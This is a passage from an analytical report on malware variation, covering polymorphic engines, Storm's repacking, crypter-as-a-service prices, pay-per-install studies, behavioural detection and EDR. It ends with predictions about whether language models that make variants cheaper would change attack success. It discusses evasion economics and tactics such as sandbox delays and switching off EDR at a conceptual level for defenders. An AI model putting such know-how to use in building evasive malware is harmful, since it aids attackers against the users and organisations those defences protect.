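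Evans also notes that the proof assumes a computer with unlimited memory. A real computer has a limited number of possible states, so the undecidability result does not strictly apply to it. In principle, a scanner could simulate a program until it either stopped or repeated a state. Perfect detection is still out of reach in practice, because even 16 kilobytes of memory have 2^131,072 possible states.

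Cohen wrote that for any particular virus there is a scheme that can detect it, and for any particular scheme there is a virus that can get past it. This is a fair description of the 1990s. Defenders only had to recognise the viruses that existed, and they could update their scanners when new ones appeared.

Diomidis Spinellis, a computer scientist, studied a problem closer to the one that antivirus companies faced. In 2003 he concluded that reliably recognising the variants of a known virus of limited length is NP-complete. Nobody has found a method that solves every case of an NP-complete problem in a reasonable time as the cases get larger, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

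Spinellis proved this by linking virus detection to satisfiability, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether any combination of true and false values makes a logical formula true. A formula with *N* variables has 2^*N* combinations. He designed a virus that carries a formula, a counter and a flag. Each generation tries the next combination, adds one to the counter, and permanently sets the flag if the combination makes the formula true.

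His example, "(*a* or *b*) and not *a*", has two variables and so four combinations. The formula is true only when *a* is false and *b* is true, which is the combination the third generation tries, so after four generations the virus has its flag set. If the formula had been impossible to satisfy, the flag would never have been set. A detector that could always tell quickly whether a file with the counter at its maximum and the flag set was a true descendant of the original virus could therefore also tell quickly whether any such formula can be satisfied, which nobody knows how to do.

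Spinellis explained why this need not worry the makers of scanners. The problem is hard only if a scanner has to be exactly right about a file's ancestry. A scanner could instead ignore the flag and the counter and report every file that contains the virus's copying code. It would be fast, and it would be wrong only about files with a combination of flag and counter that the original virus could never have produced. Such files would hardly ever occur, and users would want to know about them anyway, since they would still contain code that copies itself.

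He was less confident about the future. If viruses changed so much that only very short patterns stayed constant, scanners would either miss them or flag many legitimate files. For example, he said, an 18-gigabyte disk full of music would probably contain any given four-byte pattern by chance. There are about 4.3 billion such patterns, so each would occur about four times on the disk if the data were random. A particular 16-byte pattern would almost certainly not occur at all, so scanners needed long enough constant patterns to tell a virus from ordinary data.

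*On the Infeasibility of Modeling Polymorphic Shellcode* (Song, Locasto and colleagues, 2007) measured how much constant material remained in another kind of malicious code, called shellcode. This is a short piece of code that an attacker sends to a vulnerable program to take control of it. The researchers used six polymorphic engines to disguise the same shellcode 10,000 times each and compared the decryptors. Some engines left the same large blocks of code in every copy, which a signature could easily match. But these blocks differed between engines, so a signature for one engine did not work on another.

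The researchers then looked for something common to all decryptors. Over several weeks, a computer search found about two million different ten-byte sequences that modified nearby code in memory, as a decryptor does, and it was still finding new ones when it ended. The sequences had almost no pattern in common. They calculated that covering every possible 30-byte decryptor could take up to 2^240 signatures. They concluded that signatures might work in the short term but would become less and less useful, and that defenders would do better to model normal network traffic and treat departures from it as suspicious.

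The measurements support the first part of this conclusion better than the second. The search accepted any code that modified its surroundings, which is a much looser requirement than decrypting a working attack, as Song and colleagues acknowledged. Two million sequences are also a minute fraction of the 2^80 possible ones, so the search showed that such code is widely scattered but not how common it is. Defenders also do not need a signature for every possible decryptor, because an engine, like the Mutation Engine, still leaves traces when attackers reuse it. Existing tools could automatically find the traces left by several of the six engines in the study.

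## 2002 to 2015: variants produced on servers and sold as a service

Antivirus companies could study Dark Avenger's Mutation Engine because every virus that used it carried a copy. When victims download malware from a website, the attacker can instead keep the engine on a server and send out only the finished variants. Security researchers call this server-side polymorphism.

Keeping the engine on a server leaves defenders with only its output. An analyst has to collect and compare many variants to find out what they have in common. The attacker can change the engine at any time without updating the copies already on victims' computers. The server can also produce a new file for every download, so a fingerprint from one victim's file may match nobody else's. But the attacker has to keep a server running, and researchers can download files from it just as victims do.

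### The Storm worm

Storm got its name from the subject line of emails sent in early 2007 about a storm that had killed people in Europe. It added its victims' computers to a botnet, a network of hijacked machines that an attacker controls remotely. It spread through emails that persuaded people to click a link and install a program.

Computerwoche's *RSA*, a news report on threats to antivirus software, cites a security vendor that counted more than 40,000 distinct variants of Storm. The attackers released them in short bursts, and a variant had often stopped circulating by the time an antivirus company issued a signature for it.

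The Register (2007) reported in August that the file changed about every 30 minutes, while Stewart (2008), in *Protocols of the Storm*, put the interval at 10 minutes. Slides from Virus Bulletin's 2007 conference describe an email campaign in which the attackers repacked each file before the victim downloaded it, giving it a new fingerprint. Packing wraps a program in compression or encryption, which changes the file but not the program inside. A server that repacks its malware every 10 minutes produces 144 versions a day, so a company that needed a day to issue each fingerprint would always be about 144 versions behind.

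On the day of The Register's report, 14 of 32 antivirus products still detected the Storm file. They probably recognised something that repacking left unchanged, or some general sign of malware, because exact fingerprints would have gone out of date within half an hour. Joe Stewart, who analysed Storm for the security company SecureWorks, put "polymorphism" in quotation marks when he described it. He explained that an analyst could run a sample on an isolated test network and recover the underlying program from what it installed. This worked because Storm, like the polymorphic viruses of the 1990s, unpacked itself when run.

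### The market for crypting services

An attacker did not need to build such a system, because other criminals separately sold crypters, which are packers designed to hide malware from antivirus software. Some sellers supply the crypter itself, and others process a file the customer sends.

de la Cruz Alvarado and Pastrana Portillo (2024), in *Understanding crypter-as-a-service in a popular underground marketplace*, examined 13 years of posts in the crypter section of an English-language forum. They collected 1,492 threads and 128,384 comments from 17,751 users. About a quarter of the threads came from people asking for help or for a product. The section grew quickly after it opened in 2009. Activity dropped in 2011, possibly because hackers had leaked the details of nearly 200,000 forum members, and it never fully recovered.

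Crypters became a service because sellers had to keep updating them. Each file a crypter protects contains a stub, which decrypts the malware and runs it, much as the decryptor did in a polymorphic virus. Once an antivirus company recognises the stub, its product detects every piece of malware that uses it, and the crypter is useless until the seller replaces the stub. Customers therefore pay for updates as much as for the software. Some sellers divided the work among developers, salespeople and people who handled the payments.

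Jeannot, Marion and colleagues (2026), in *Inside Crypter-as-a-Service*, studied 491 threads from a Russian-language forum, posted between January 2020 and August 2025. They found these prices:

| What the customer buys | Price in US dollars |
|---|---|
| One file, processed by an automated service | 7 to 250 |
| One file, processed by hand | 10 to 1,000 |
| Subscription with regular updates | 20 to 3,000 a month |
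| Source code or a complete crypting business | 1,500 to 20,000 |
| A developer who works for one customer only | 2,000 to 15,000 a month |

One service that opened in 2022 was even cheaper. It charged $5 for a single file or $109 a month for unlimited files. It renewed its stub every four hours, or about 180 times a month, so each renewal cost roughly 60 cents on the monthly plan. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) gives a higher starting price of $25 for a single automated job.

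Jeannot and colleagues report that sellers sometimes had to renew their stubs every 24 to 48 hours to stay ahead of detection. Customers who ran continuous campaigns asked for new builds daily or two to three times a week, and needed a replacement within hours if an antivirus product detected the current one. Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, quotes a seller who promised to update any detected file within 48 hours. A customer with no programming skill could therefore pay to have a detected build replaced within a few hours to two days.

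According to the Australian Cyber Security Centre, this leads defenders to share more malware detections, each of which is useful for a shorter time. By the time one organisation has discovered a file and told the others, the attacker may already have had it processed again.

Price was a poor guide to quality. According to Jeannot and colleagues, experienced forum members believed that most crypter sellers were swindlers or did poor work. Customers of a cheap service also shared its stub, so the detection of one customer's malware could expose everyone else's. A file that looked new cost a few dollars, but these problems led some attackers to pay thousands of dollars a month for their own developer to get dependable evasion. They complained that public services were too slow, too unstable or too widely shared.

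The price data, which the researchers do not break down by year, overlap with the first years of widely available language models. The trade in crypters is much older. Sellers were advertising them on the English-language forum by 2009, and the 2010 market for infected computers shows how routinely attackers repacked their files.

### Pay-per-install

By 2010 an attacker could also pay a service, known as pay-per-install, to put malware on a set number of victims' computers. Many of these services bought access to the computers from affiliates, who installed a small program called a downloader by tricking people or breaking into their machines. The downloader then fetched and ran the customers' malware. A thousand installations cost $100 to $180 in the most sought-after countries, such as the United States and Britain, and as little as $7 or $8 in the cheapest, mostly in Asia.

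For *Measuring Pay-per-Install*, Caballero, Grier and colleagues infiltrated four of these services between August 2010 and February 2011. They wrote programs that imitated the downloaders and repeatedly requested malware from the services, using connections that appeared to come from 15 countries. The programs saved the files without installing them, and did not report installations, so that no affiliate would earn money from the research. The researchers then ran each new file in a closed environment and classified it by its network traffic.

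The researchers downloaded 1,060,895 files, of which only 9,153 were distinct. This is partly because they requested files very often and from many places at once, but the ratio also shows that these services usually sent the same file to many victims. Rustock, a program for sending spam, accounted for 61,017 downloads in August 2010 but only 15 distinct files.

The customers usually did their own repacking, with tools bought from other criminals. On average, a malware family changed its file at least once every 11 days. The average was 6.5 days for the ten families that the researchers downloaded most often, excluding kits with many independent users. Including two slow families raises this average, and the median is about three days. Securitysuite, a fake antivirus program, changed about every nine hours and produced 100 distinct files in the month. Hiloti, which installed other malware,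 changed about every 18 hours, and Rustock about every two days. One unidentified family used a single file for four weeks.

These attackers could have changed their files far more often. The Zlob service let its affiliates request a new copy of its downloader from a website. The researchers requested one affiliate's copy 27 times in a row and received 27 different working files. More of the services' customers would presumably have used this method if a new file for every victim had been worth much to them. Caballero and colleagues interpret the repacking rate as a sign of how much an attacker worries about signatures. By that standard, the makers of Securitysuite were very worried, much more than Rustock's operators, although both distributed their malware throughout August.

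Repacking also left the malware's network traffic largely unchanged. The researchers wrote traffic signatures using the August downloads, and these signatures classified 92 per cent of that month's downloads. Without updates, they classified 86 per cent of September's downloads and 77 per cent of October's. When each distinct file is counted only once, the signatures classified just 36 per cent of files. The researchers point out that one unfamiliar program could account for many of the failures if its owner repacked it often enough.

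### Counts of files and counts of families

The best-known malware statistics count files. AV-TEST, an institute that tests antivirus products, reports on its page *Malware* that over 450,000 new malicious programs and potentially unwanted applications (such as programs that insert advertisements into web pages) appear each day, or more than 160 million a year. Its running total goes back to 1984 and never falls, because old samples stay in it. AV-TEST was already publishing the same daily figure in July 2022. The 2022 page also says that many samples are active only briefly and that few pose a permanent threat.

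Unwanted software is a large business in its own right. *Investigating Commercial Pay-Per-Install and the Distribution of Unwanted Software* reports that developers paid distribution networks between $0.10 and $1.50 per installation, and that these networks generated over 60 million download attempts a week, nearly three times as many as malware did.

Verizon, an American telecommunications company, publishes an annual study of security incidents. Verizon (2015) found that 70 to 90 per cent of malware samples were unique to a single organisation, depending on the source of the data. "Unique" here means only that no other known file was identical. The company explained that criminals made simple changes to the same program, and it warned readers not to assume that an unfamiliar file was malware written especially for them. The data covered only malware that the contributors' security products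 had caught.

A year later, Verizon's *2016 Data Breach Investigations Report* compared almost 3.8 million file fingerprints and found only about 20,000, or 0.5 per cent, at more than one organisation. In one of its larger datasets, the first and last sightings of 99 per cent of fingerprints were no more than 58 seconds apart. Most files appeared only once, so their lifespan counted as zero, but the malware inside them could have run on a victim's computer for months. A blocklist of exact fingerprints would have stopped almost nothing in that dataset, because nearly every file had disappeared before anybody could have added it.

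The number of families behind most malware activity grew far less than the number of malicious files. Verizon attributed about 70 per cent of all malware activity in 2014 to 20 families. In 2005, seven families had accounted for the same share. Antivirus companies counted fewer than a million unique malicious programs in 2008 and over a billion in 2014, according to *A Close Look at a Daily Dataset of Malware Samples* (Ugarte-Pedrero, Graziano and Balzarotti, 2018).

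These three researchers wanted to know what so many files contained. They took every new file that a large security company received from other organisations on 18 November 2015, in the busiest week of that quarter. Only 172,612 of the 1,261,882 files, or 13.7 per cent, were ordinary Windows programs. Many of the others were documents and web pages. Roughly 265,000 were components of firmware, the software built into a computer's hardware. These were included because VirusTotal, a website that scans uploaded files with dozens of antivirus products, had just launched a firmware analysis service and was adding firmware in bulk.

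Antivirus labels placed 118,605 of the Windows programs in 1,057 families. Two families, Allaple and Virut, made up 70,425 of these, or 59 per cent. The other 1,055 families averaged about 46 samples each. Allaple and Virut were both more than ten years old, and neither needed a server to produce its variants. Allaple is a polymorphic worm that makes many different copies of itself on each computer. Virut infects other programs, and each infected program becomes a new file. In 2015, the largest sources of "new" Windows malware used the methods of the 1990s, and analysts could identify them easily.

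Most of the new files were also easy to detect. VirusTotal had results for 163,543 of the Windows programs, mostly from the day it received them, and at least five antivirus products flagged 77 per cent. No product flagged 13 per cent, though many of those were probably harmless. The sample is biased in the defenders' favour, because a file enters such a collection only after somebody has obtained a copy.

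The volume still created work for defenders. Ugarte-Pedrero and colleagues estimated that analysing one day's Windows programs automatically would take about 600 machines running for a day. This left some 26,000 files unexplained, and a quick look at each would have taken one analyst more than 100 working days. After six analysts examined a sample of these files, the researchers estimated that between 63 and 72 per cent of the 26,000 were harmless. Of all the Windows programs, about 16 per cent did not run properly in the test environment because they were damaged, lacked a component or were waiting for a user to do something.

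Families are not an exact unit either. Antivirus companies often gave the same program different names, and some of their labels were too general to identify a family. A family count also does not measure how many people a program harmed. *A Deep Dive into VirusTotal* (2022) studied 235 million files that the website received in one year and found 4,900 families with at least 100 samples each. The families' relative sizes differed considerably from what a large security vendor saw on its customers' computers, and the study concluded that the website's data may be a poor guide to a family's effect on real users.

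A count of unique files therefore depends on how often malware changes its form and on what the collectors choose to collect. It does not measure how many computers the malware infected, how long it went undetected or what the attacker gained. It would also be a poor way to look for the effects of AI. Verizon had already found that 99.5 per cent of fingerprints each appeared at only one organisation, so that share could hardly rise further, however many variants a language model might later produce.

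## The move to behavioural detection and how attackers responded

By the early 2000s new malware was appearing faster than antivirus companies could comfortably describe it file by file. *Semantics-Aware Malware Detection* (Christodorescu, Jha and colleagues, 2005) cites Symantec's counts of new viruses and worms, which rose from 445 in the first half of 2002 to 7,360 in the second half of 2004. Many of these belonged to large families whose members did much the same things, so researchers looked for ways to recognise what a program does, whatever its code looks like.

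### Recognising what code would do

The 2005 method was still static detection, but it searched for code with a particular effect instead of particular bytes. An analyst described a malicious behaviour in a template, a short program in which variables stood for the details that differ between variants. One template described a program that decrypts itself by reading data from one area of memory, transforming it, writing the result to another area and then running that result.

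Christodorescu and colleagues defined a match by assuming that the template and the suspect code start with identical memory. The code matches if it meets three conditions for some choice of values for the template's variables. Every memory location that the template changes must end up with the same value in both. The code must make all the template's requests to the operating system in the same order, though it may make others in between. If the template finishes by running code it has just written to memory, the suspect code must do so too.

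The researchers proved that no procedure can decide this correctly for every program, much as Cohen had for viruses in general. Their tool therefore handled only certain disguises. It ignored extra instructions between two steps of the template if they changed no value that mattered.

They tested the tool on 21 email worms, seven from each of three families. The decryption template matched all 18 worms that the tool could analyse. The disassembler, which translates a file back into readable instructions, failed on the other three, and the researchers did not count these as misses. Counting them gives a detection rate of 86 per cent. McAfee's scanner used 13 signatures for the same 21 worms.

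The researchers then made 60 variants of one worm by adding filler code that had no effect. Their tool recognised 59 of them, while McAfee's scanner recognised 21. The test favoured their tool, which they had designed to ignore filler. Dalla Preda, Christodorescu and Jha later proved that the method catches every variant that uses certain common disguises, but the proof does not apply to files that the disassembler cannot read.

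In a collection of 2,000 harmless programs, the tool raised no false alarms on those it could disassemble. If these were a random sample, the true rate was probably below about 0.15 per cent, which could still mean several false alarms on a computer with a few thousand programs. Speed was a bigger problem. The tool took an average of 165 seconds per harmless program, or almost four days for the whole collection, even though none was larger than 150 kilobytes.

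### Behaviour models on the user's computer

Kolbitsch, Milani Comparetti and colleagues made detection fast enough for an ordinary computer by doing the slow analysis in advance. In *Effective and Efficient Malware Detection at the End Host* (2009), they ran malware in an emulator and recorded its system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system. From these they built a graph that linked two calls whenever the second used something the first had produced. One graph showed the worm Allaple creating a copy of itself and starting that copy three times with different instructions. The scanner on the user's computer only had to check whether each running program's calls were linked in the same way.

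The researchers built their graphs from 300 samples of six families. Kaspersky's scanner divided these into 102 variants, but 44 graphs were enough to detect 279 of the samples. A single graph covered all 50 samples of Allaple, which in 2015 was still one of the two largest sources of "new" Windows malware. They then tried the graphs on 263 other samples.

| Family | Samples tested | Samples of variants already studied | Samples detected | Share detected |
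|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allaple | 50 | 50 | 45 | 90% |
| Mydoom | 50 | 44 | 45 | 90% |
| Mytob | 50 | 26 | 36 | 72% |
| Bagle | 50 | 26 | 30 | 60% |
| Netsky | 13 | 5 | 7 | 54% |
| Agent | 50 | 4 | 5 | 10% |
| All | 263 | 155 | 168 | 64% |

The scanner detected 92 per cent of the samples whose variant it had already analysed and 23 per cent of the rest. It usually recognised new files that did the same things, but missed most versions that did something different. It did worst on Agent because antivirus companies used that name for many programs with little in common. The true rates were probably somewhat lower, since Kolbitsch and colleagues discarded samples that showed no interesting activity in their test environment.

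The false-alarm test covered only five everyday programs, including two web browsers and an email program, and the scanner raised no alarms. When the researchers switched off the most complex checks on how the requests were related, all five set off alarms. Harmless software makes many of the same requests as malware, so the requests alone are weak evidence of malware. Canzanese (2013) cites earlier research that reached the same conclusion. The full scanner slowed most tasks by 2 to 8 per cent, but building a large program from its source code took 40 per cent longer.

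These results show why changing malware's form leaves so much of its behaviour in place. The rewritten program must still make its requests to the operating system, so its author can evade a behaviour model only by finding another way to do the same job. In 2009, Kolbitsch and colleagues thought this would take considerable manual work and be difficult to automate.

### Sandboxes, cloud services and endpoint detection

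Commercial products came to combine several kinds of evidence. Defenders run a suspect file in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, and record what it does. A cloud reputation service compares the file with what the antivirus company has seen on its other customers' computers. A file that changes for every victim is always new to such a service, which can be a warning sign, although plenty of legitimate software is rare too. Machine-learning classifiers, trained on known examples, can use a file's contents, its behaviour, or circumstances such as where it came from to estimate whether it is malicious.

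Endpoint detection and response (EDR) extends this from single files to activity across the whole computer. A sensor on each machine records which programs start, what they change and where they connect. It sends these records to a central service, where software and human analysts look for suspicious combinations of events and can stop a program or cut the machine off from the network. In eWeek's *Malware-Free Intrusions on the Rise* (2014), CrowdStrike's chief technology officer, Dmitri Alperovitch, described tracking everything that executed on a machine. CrowdStrike's *2020 Global Threat Report* (2020) put the volume of events at more than three trillion a week.

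Few of these events turn out to matter. ASIS International (2026) reports that CrowdStrike's threat hunters identify more than 14 million leads a day and send customers about 36,000 notifications a year. That is roughly 140,000 leads for each notification, which shows how much sorting the method requires. The ratio is not a false-alarm rate, because one intrusion can produce many leads.

### The Dofoil outbreak of March 2018

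Microsoft described how these methods worked together in *Behavior monitoring combined with machine learning spoils a massive Dofoil coin mining campaign* (2018). Dofoil is a family of programs that download other malware. In this campaign it installed a coin miner, which uses the victim's computer to earn cryptocurrency for the attacker. The timeline below also draws on Microsoft's later investigation.

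| Time in 2018 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Mid-February | Attackers tampered with the update of MediaGet, a file-sharing program, to install a version with a hidden back door |
| 1 March | They began sending Dofoil through the back door |
| 6 March, just before noon Pacific time | Microsoft's antivirus software blocked more than 80,000 copies of new Dofoil variants |
| Milliseconds after the first behavioural signal | Cloud classifiers began blocking the files on the basis of information about them |
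| Seconds later | Other classifiers confirmed the verdict from the files themselves and from sandbox runs |
| Within minutes | More sandbox results arrived, and an automatic alert warned Microsoft's staff of a possible outbreak |
| Within 15 minutes of identifying the outbreak | Microsoft sent new protection directly to customers' computers |
| Over the next 12 hours | Microsoft recorded more than 400,000 copies, 73 per cent of them in Russia |

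According to Microsoft, the first signal was the unusual way Dofoil kept itself running on the computer. The classifiers gave the early blocks generated names, such as Fuery and Cloxer, because no analyst had yet identified the malware family. Changing the file every ten minutes, as Storm's operators had done, would have helped the attackers little if each new file still behaved the same way. Speed also mattered more than usual, because a coin miner earns money only while it runs.

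This is Microsoft's account of its own product, and the company could count only the copies that the product blocked. Microsoft later wrote that its cloud classifiers had blocked "most instances at first sight", so some copies got further. The figure of milliseconds also applies only to the outbreak of 6 March, and the campaign had begun about three weeks earlier. SecurityWeek pointed out at the time that Microsoft had not explained how the computers were first compromised. Microsoft then traced most of the malicious files to the altered MediaGet.

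Defenders kept using the older methods alongside behavioural detection. Microsoft reports that checks made before the program ran blocked Dexphot, another polymorphic threat, in most cases. Behavioural classifiers caught copies that got past those checks.

### Where behavioural detection fails

A sandbox can reveal only what a program does during the test, which Kolbitsch and colleagues called the fundamental limitation of analysing malware by running it. The altered MediaGet worked like the original, shared 98 per cent of its code and waited an hour before contacting the attackers, so a sandbox that ran it for a few minutes would have shown only an ordinary file-sharing program. Other malware checks for signs that it is in a test environment, and Microsoft's *Hunting down Dofoil with Windows Defender ATP* (2018) examines the methods Dofoil used to resist analysis. Delays work less well against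 a sensor on the victim's own computer, because the malware must eventually act there, but by then the defender has less time to respond.

The opposite problem is that legitimate activity can look just like an intrusion. In a summary of its August 2026 threat-hunting report, CrowdStrike (2026) says that AI agents that employees use for work now produce 2.5 times as many leads as manual activity. The company warns that this makes malicious behaviour harder to distinguish from the agents' normal activity.

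Sensors also cover only some of the devices on a network. CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* says that firewalls and other equipment at the edge of a network often have little EDR coverage and keep few records. One group that the company links to China had access to a victim's network for 22 months after targeting such equipment. Criminals have also run ransomware on an unmonitored device, in one 2025 case a webcam, and used it to encrypt files on other computers over the network.

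### Attacks without malware

An attacker can avoid many of these defences by using no malware. Someone who logs in with a stolen password, for example, looks like an employee. By contrast, TechRepublic's *CrowdStrike's security software targets bad guys, not their malware* quotes a paper in which the company says that even malware that no antivirus product recognises is "very noisy", because it appears as an unfamiliar program, changes files and settings, and contacts other computers.

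CrowdStrike's 2026 report describes a group that called companies' help desks and persuaded staff to reset employees' passwords. In one 2025 intrusion, the group took three hours to copy the database that holds a network's account credentials, and accessed only one monitored computer. Another group persuaded a law firm employee to let it in through a legitimate remote-support tool. Within four minutes, it was trying to copy files out, using an ordinary file-transfer program and then a commercial storage service. CrowdStrike's analysts noticed before it had finished.

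Attackers also interfere with the protection itself, which, like the earlier methods, requires no new malware variant. In another case, the intruders used a stolen account to set the victim's EDR software to ignore activity in one location.

CrowdStrike reports that 82 per cent of its detections in 2025 were "malware-free", up from 51 per cent in 2020. Its 2020 report defined malware-free attacks as those in which the attacker's initial tactic did not write a file, or part of one, to disk. This definition includes attacks whose malicious code runs only in memory and, read literally, intrusions that begin with a stolen password and end with ransomware. If CrowdStrike still uses this definition, some of the 82 per cent involved malicious code that the attackers may have wanted to disguise.

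The years do not match either. The 2020 report gives 40 per cent for 2018 and 51 per cent for 2019. The 2026 report gives the 51 per cent for 2020, and ITPro's *Malware-free attacks surged in 2024 as attackers drop malicious software* gives the 40 per cent for 2019. The later reports may have labelled the early figures by year of publication. The share rose either way, but malware did not necessarily become less common. If the number of malware detections had stayed the same, a little over four times as many malware-free detections would have produced the same change. CrowdStrike could also record more malware-free detections simply by monitoring more cloud services and user accounts.

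Other counts show a similar pattern but measure different things. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that malware was absent from 81 per cent of the intrusions CrowdStrike studied in the year to June 2025, all of which were interactive, meaning that a person operated inside the victim's network. CrowdStrike's next threat-hunting report also included automated attacks, so THE Journal's *Cloud Crime on the Rise as Attackers Exploit Trust* (2026) cautions against comparing that report's overall intrusion figures with those of earlier years. The Hacker News' *Threat Actors Don’t Want Better Attacks. They Want Repeatable Ones* (2026) reports that another security company, Bitdefender, found built-in tools in 84 per cent of its high-severity incidents. Attackers can use such tools alongside malware, so this figure is not a count of malware-free attacks.

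CrowdStrike attributes part of the change to improvements in EDR, which it says led ransomware groups to choose methods that keep them away from heavily monitored computers. The company sells EDR, so it has an interest in this explanation, but the explanation fits what these groups did. Another reason is probably that companies have moved much of their data to online services, where a thief may need only a password.

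Attackers who don't use malware have no use for cheaper variants, but many others still pay to disguise their files. In CrowdStrike's index of criminal activity, the average price of a crypter, a tool for disguising malware, was 11.4 per cent higher in 2025 than in 2024.

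## What the record before AI predicts about cheaper variation

Attackers had been automating variation for about thirty years before language models became widely available. Mutation engines, virus construction kits, repacking servers and crypting services each made new variants cheaper or quicker to produce. The results were similar enough to support five predictions about what happens if language models make variants cheaper still. Language models may also help attackers find software flaws or write convincing emails, but a rise in attacks for those reasons would neither confirm nor refute the predictions, which concern only the effect of cheaper variants.

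### Sample counts will rise much faster than successful attacks

A new file costs an attacker very little, but a successful attack also requires a victim, a way in and usually a way to make money. Symantec counted more than sixteen times as many new viruses and worms in the second half of 2004 as in the first half of 2002. Payment fraud grew far more slowly. *The Changing Cost of Cybercrime*, a post on the Cambridge security blog Light Blue Touchpaper, reported that payment fraud had doubled in the seven years since the same researchers' 2012 study, and that the overall pattern of cybercrime was "much the same". The full study, *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime*, found that about half of all property crime was online, as the researchers had guessed in 2012. This is only a rough comparison, because the periods do not match and new crimes such as ransomware had appeared.

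Even a count of infections is a poor measure of how many attacks succeed. Verizon recorded 7,951 incidents of ordinary criminal malware in its 2015 data, of which 49, or 0.6 per cent, led to a confirmed disclosure of data. Of the 247 espionage incidents, 155, or 63 per cent, led to one. The 49 cases understate the harm from criminal malware, because ransomware can lock a victim's files without disclosing them and Verizon had little detail on most of the incidents.

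Cheaper variants save an attacker little if rebuilding malware is a small part of a campaign's cost. Suppose a campaign costs $2,000, including $200 for ten rebuilds to replace detected variants. If a language model cuts the price of a rebuild from $20 to $1, the campaign costs $1,810, or 9.5 per cent less. Even free rebuilds would save only 10 per cent.

Lower costs should lead to more attacks. An attacker with a fixed budget can now afford 10.5 per cent more campaigns, and the increase will be larger if lower costs also attract new attackers. If the number of campaigns is proportional to *C*^(−*e*), where *C* is the cost of a campaign and *e* measures how strongly attackers respond to it, then *e* = 1 gives the 10.5 per cent increase and *e* = 2 gives 22 per cent. The number of campaigns would double only if *e* were about 7, meaning that a 1 per cent fall in cost produced roughly 7 per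 cent more campaigns.

The attacker could instead spend the saving on more variants, making 200 rebuilds for the original $2,000 rather than ten. Analysts might then collect twenty times as many files from a campaign that reached no more victims than before.

Additional campaigns also compete with each other. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) studied discussions of AI on cybercrime forums. It found that people who earned money from ads on low-quality websites responded to falling income by generating more pages, which crowded the market further. Malware campaigns differ from these websites in many ways, but they too have a limited supply of victims.

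This prediction would be wrong if successful attacks that depend on disguised malware rose about as fast as the number of distinct samples, while other attacks did not. News reports would be a poor source for this test. *A “sophisticated attack”?* (Collier and Clayton, 2022) observes that people report almost every cybercrime as a "sophisticated attack", and that they have incentives to describe very ordinary events this way.

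### Exact fingerprints will fail first, while shared features and behaviour will last longer

Any change to a file, however simple, defeats an exact fingerprint. Shared code and behaviour take more work to change.

In the 2010 pay-per-install study, for example, traffic signatures kept working after the malware's file had changed many times. Unit 42's commentary on Verizon's findings, *2015 Verizon Data Breach Investigations Report (DBIR)*, warned that small alterations could produce endless variants, all of which would evade traditional signatures. This is true of fingerprints but too broad for signatures in general, since many antivirus products kept detecting Storm however often its file changed.

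The features that malware variants share do not always last, as the metamorphic virus Evol showed. The behaviour models of Kolbitsch and colleagues missed most new versions that behaved differently.

The prediction would be wrong if detection by shared features and behaviour stopped working against model-written variants about as quickly as detection by fingerprints did. The test would have to use functional variants, because a broken program can escape behavioural detection by doing nothing.

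### Detection will recover after a lag, and the lag will be the attacker's gain

Defenders have usually caught up with a variant once they had samples of it. In less than three weeks, for example, Solomon's scanner went from missing hundreds of Bontchev's test files to missing one. Until defenders catch up, the attacker can use the variant freely.

The value of that time depends on the attack. In the breaches with known timing in Verizon's 2015 data, 82 per cent of attackers broke in within minutes, while 68 per cent took days to get the data out. The quick break-ins came mostly from a phishing campaign that used the password-stealing malware Dridex, and the slow thefts mostly from malware on shops' payment terminals. If defenders had taken a day to detect each attack, they would have been too late to stop almost all the break-ins but might have interrupted many of the thefts.

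This prediction would be wrong if scanners still missed most copies of a model-written variant weeks after defenders had obtained it. But an attacker who keeps releasing new variants may stay ahead even if defenders eventually detect every one, and how far ahead depends on how quickly the attacker releases them and how quickly defenders respond.

### How detection lag and rebuild time interact

Suppose an attacker uses one variant until defenders detect it, takes some time to replace it, and then repeats the cycle. If *D* is the detection lag and *R* is the rebuild time, the attacker has an undetected variant for this share of the time:

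*D* / (*D* + *R*)

If defenders take 24 hours to detect a variant and the attacker then takes 72 hours to build a new one, the attacker has an undetected variant for 24 of every 96 hours, or 25 per cent of the time. Cutting the rebuild time to one hour raises this to 24 of every 25 hours, or 96 per cent.

If an independent behavioural check also stops 95 per cent of runs, whatever the file looks like, only 5 per cent of the runs that escape the scanner succeed. The share of all runs that succeed then falls from 25 to 1.25 per cent in the first case and from 96 to 4.8 per cent in the second.

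Faster rebuilding multiplies the attacker's success rate by 3.84 with or without the behavioural check, but the check lowers the rate both before and after that increase, so fewer extra runs succeed. If the attacker makes 10,000 runs spread evenly over time, faster rebuilding adds 7,100 successful runs without the check and 355 with it.

A success rate as low as 4.8 per cent can mislead on its own, because an attacker may need only one success. Over twenty independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 63 per cent with fast rebuilding, compared with 22 per cent with slow rebuilding.

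The table gives some other invented cases.

| Detection lag | Rebuild time | Share of time undetected | Share after the behavioural check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 72 hours | 25% | 1.25% |
| 24 hours | 4 hours | 86% | 4.3% |
| 24 hours | 1 hour | 96% | 4.8% |
| 1 hour | 1 hour | 50% | 2.5% |
| 15 minutes | 1 hour | 20% | 1% |

An attacker who already uses a crypting service that replaces detected files within four hours gets an uplift of only about 12 per cent from cutting this to one hour. The much larger gain over a 72-hour rebuild doesn't apply to this attacker. Defenders can also cancel the attacker's gain by detecting variants faster. If they detect each one within 15 minutes, an attacker who rebuilds in an hour does worse than the slow attacker in the first row.

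The formula assumes that the attacker notices each detection at once, keeps no spare variants and attacks at a steady rate. An attacker who has a spare variant that the new signature misses loses no time. An attacker who waits for a working variant before attacking loses time but wastes no attempts. The formula also treats the detection lag as constant, although antivirus products differ and users install updates at different times.

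Another assumption is that every new variant starts out undetected. Suppose instead that defenders recognise a feature that a share *g* of rebuilt variants still contain. If each rebuild is an independent attempt, the attacker needs 1/(1 − *g*) rebuilds on average to get an undetected variant, so *R* becomes *R*/(1 − *g*). If nine rebuilds in ten fail, an attacker who takes an hour for each has an undetected variant about 71 per cent of the time, and one who takes 72 hours has one about 3 per cent of the time. If every rebuild contains the feature, the attacker never gets an undetected variant, however fast the rebuilds are.

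The behavioural check may not be independent either. When it stops a run, defenders may obtain a copy of the new variant and detect it sooner, as Microsoft did in the Dofoil outbreak. Better behavioural detection can therefore also shorten the detection lag.

### Wide use will follow packaging as a kit or service

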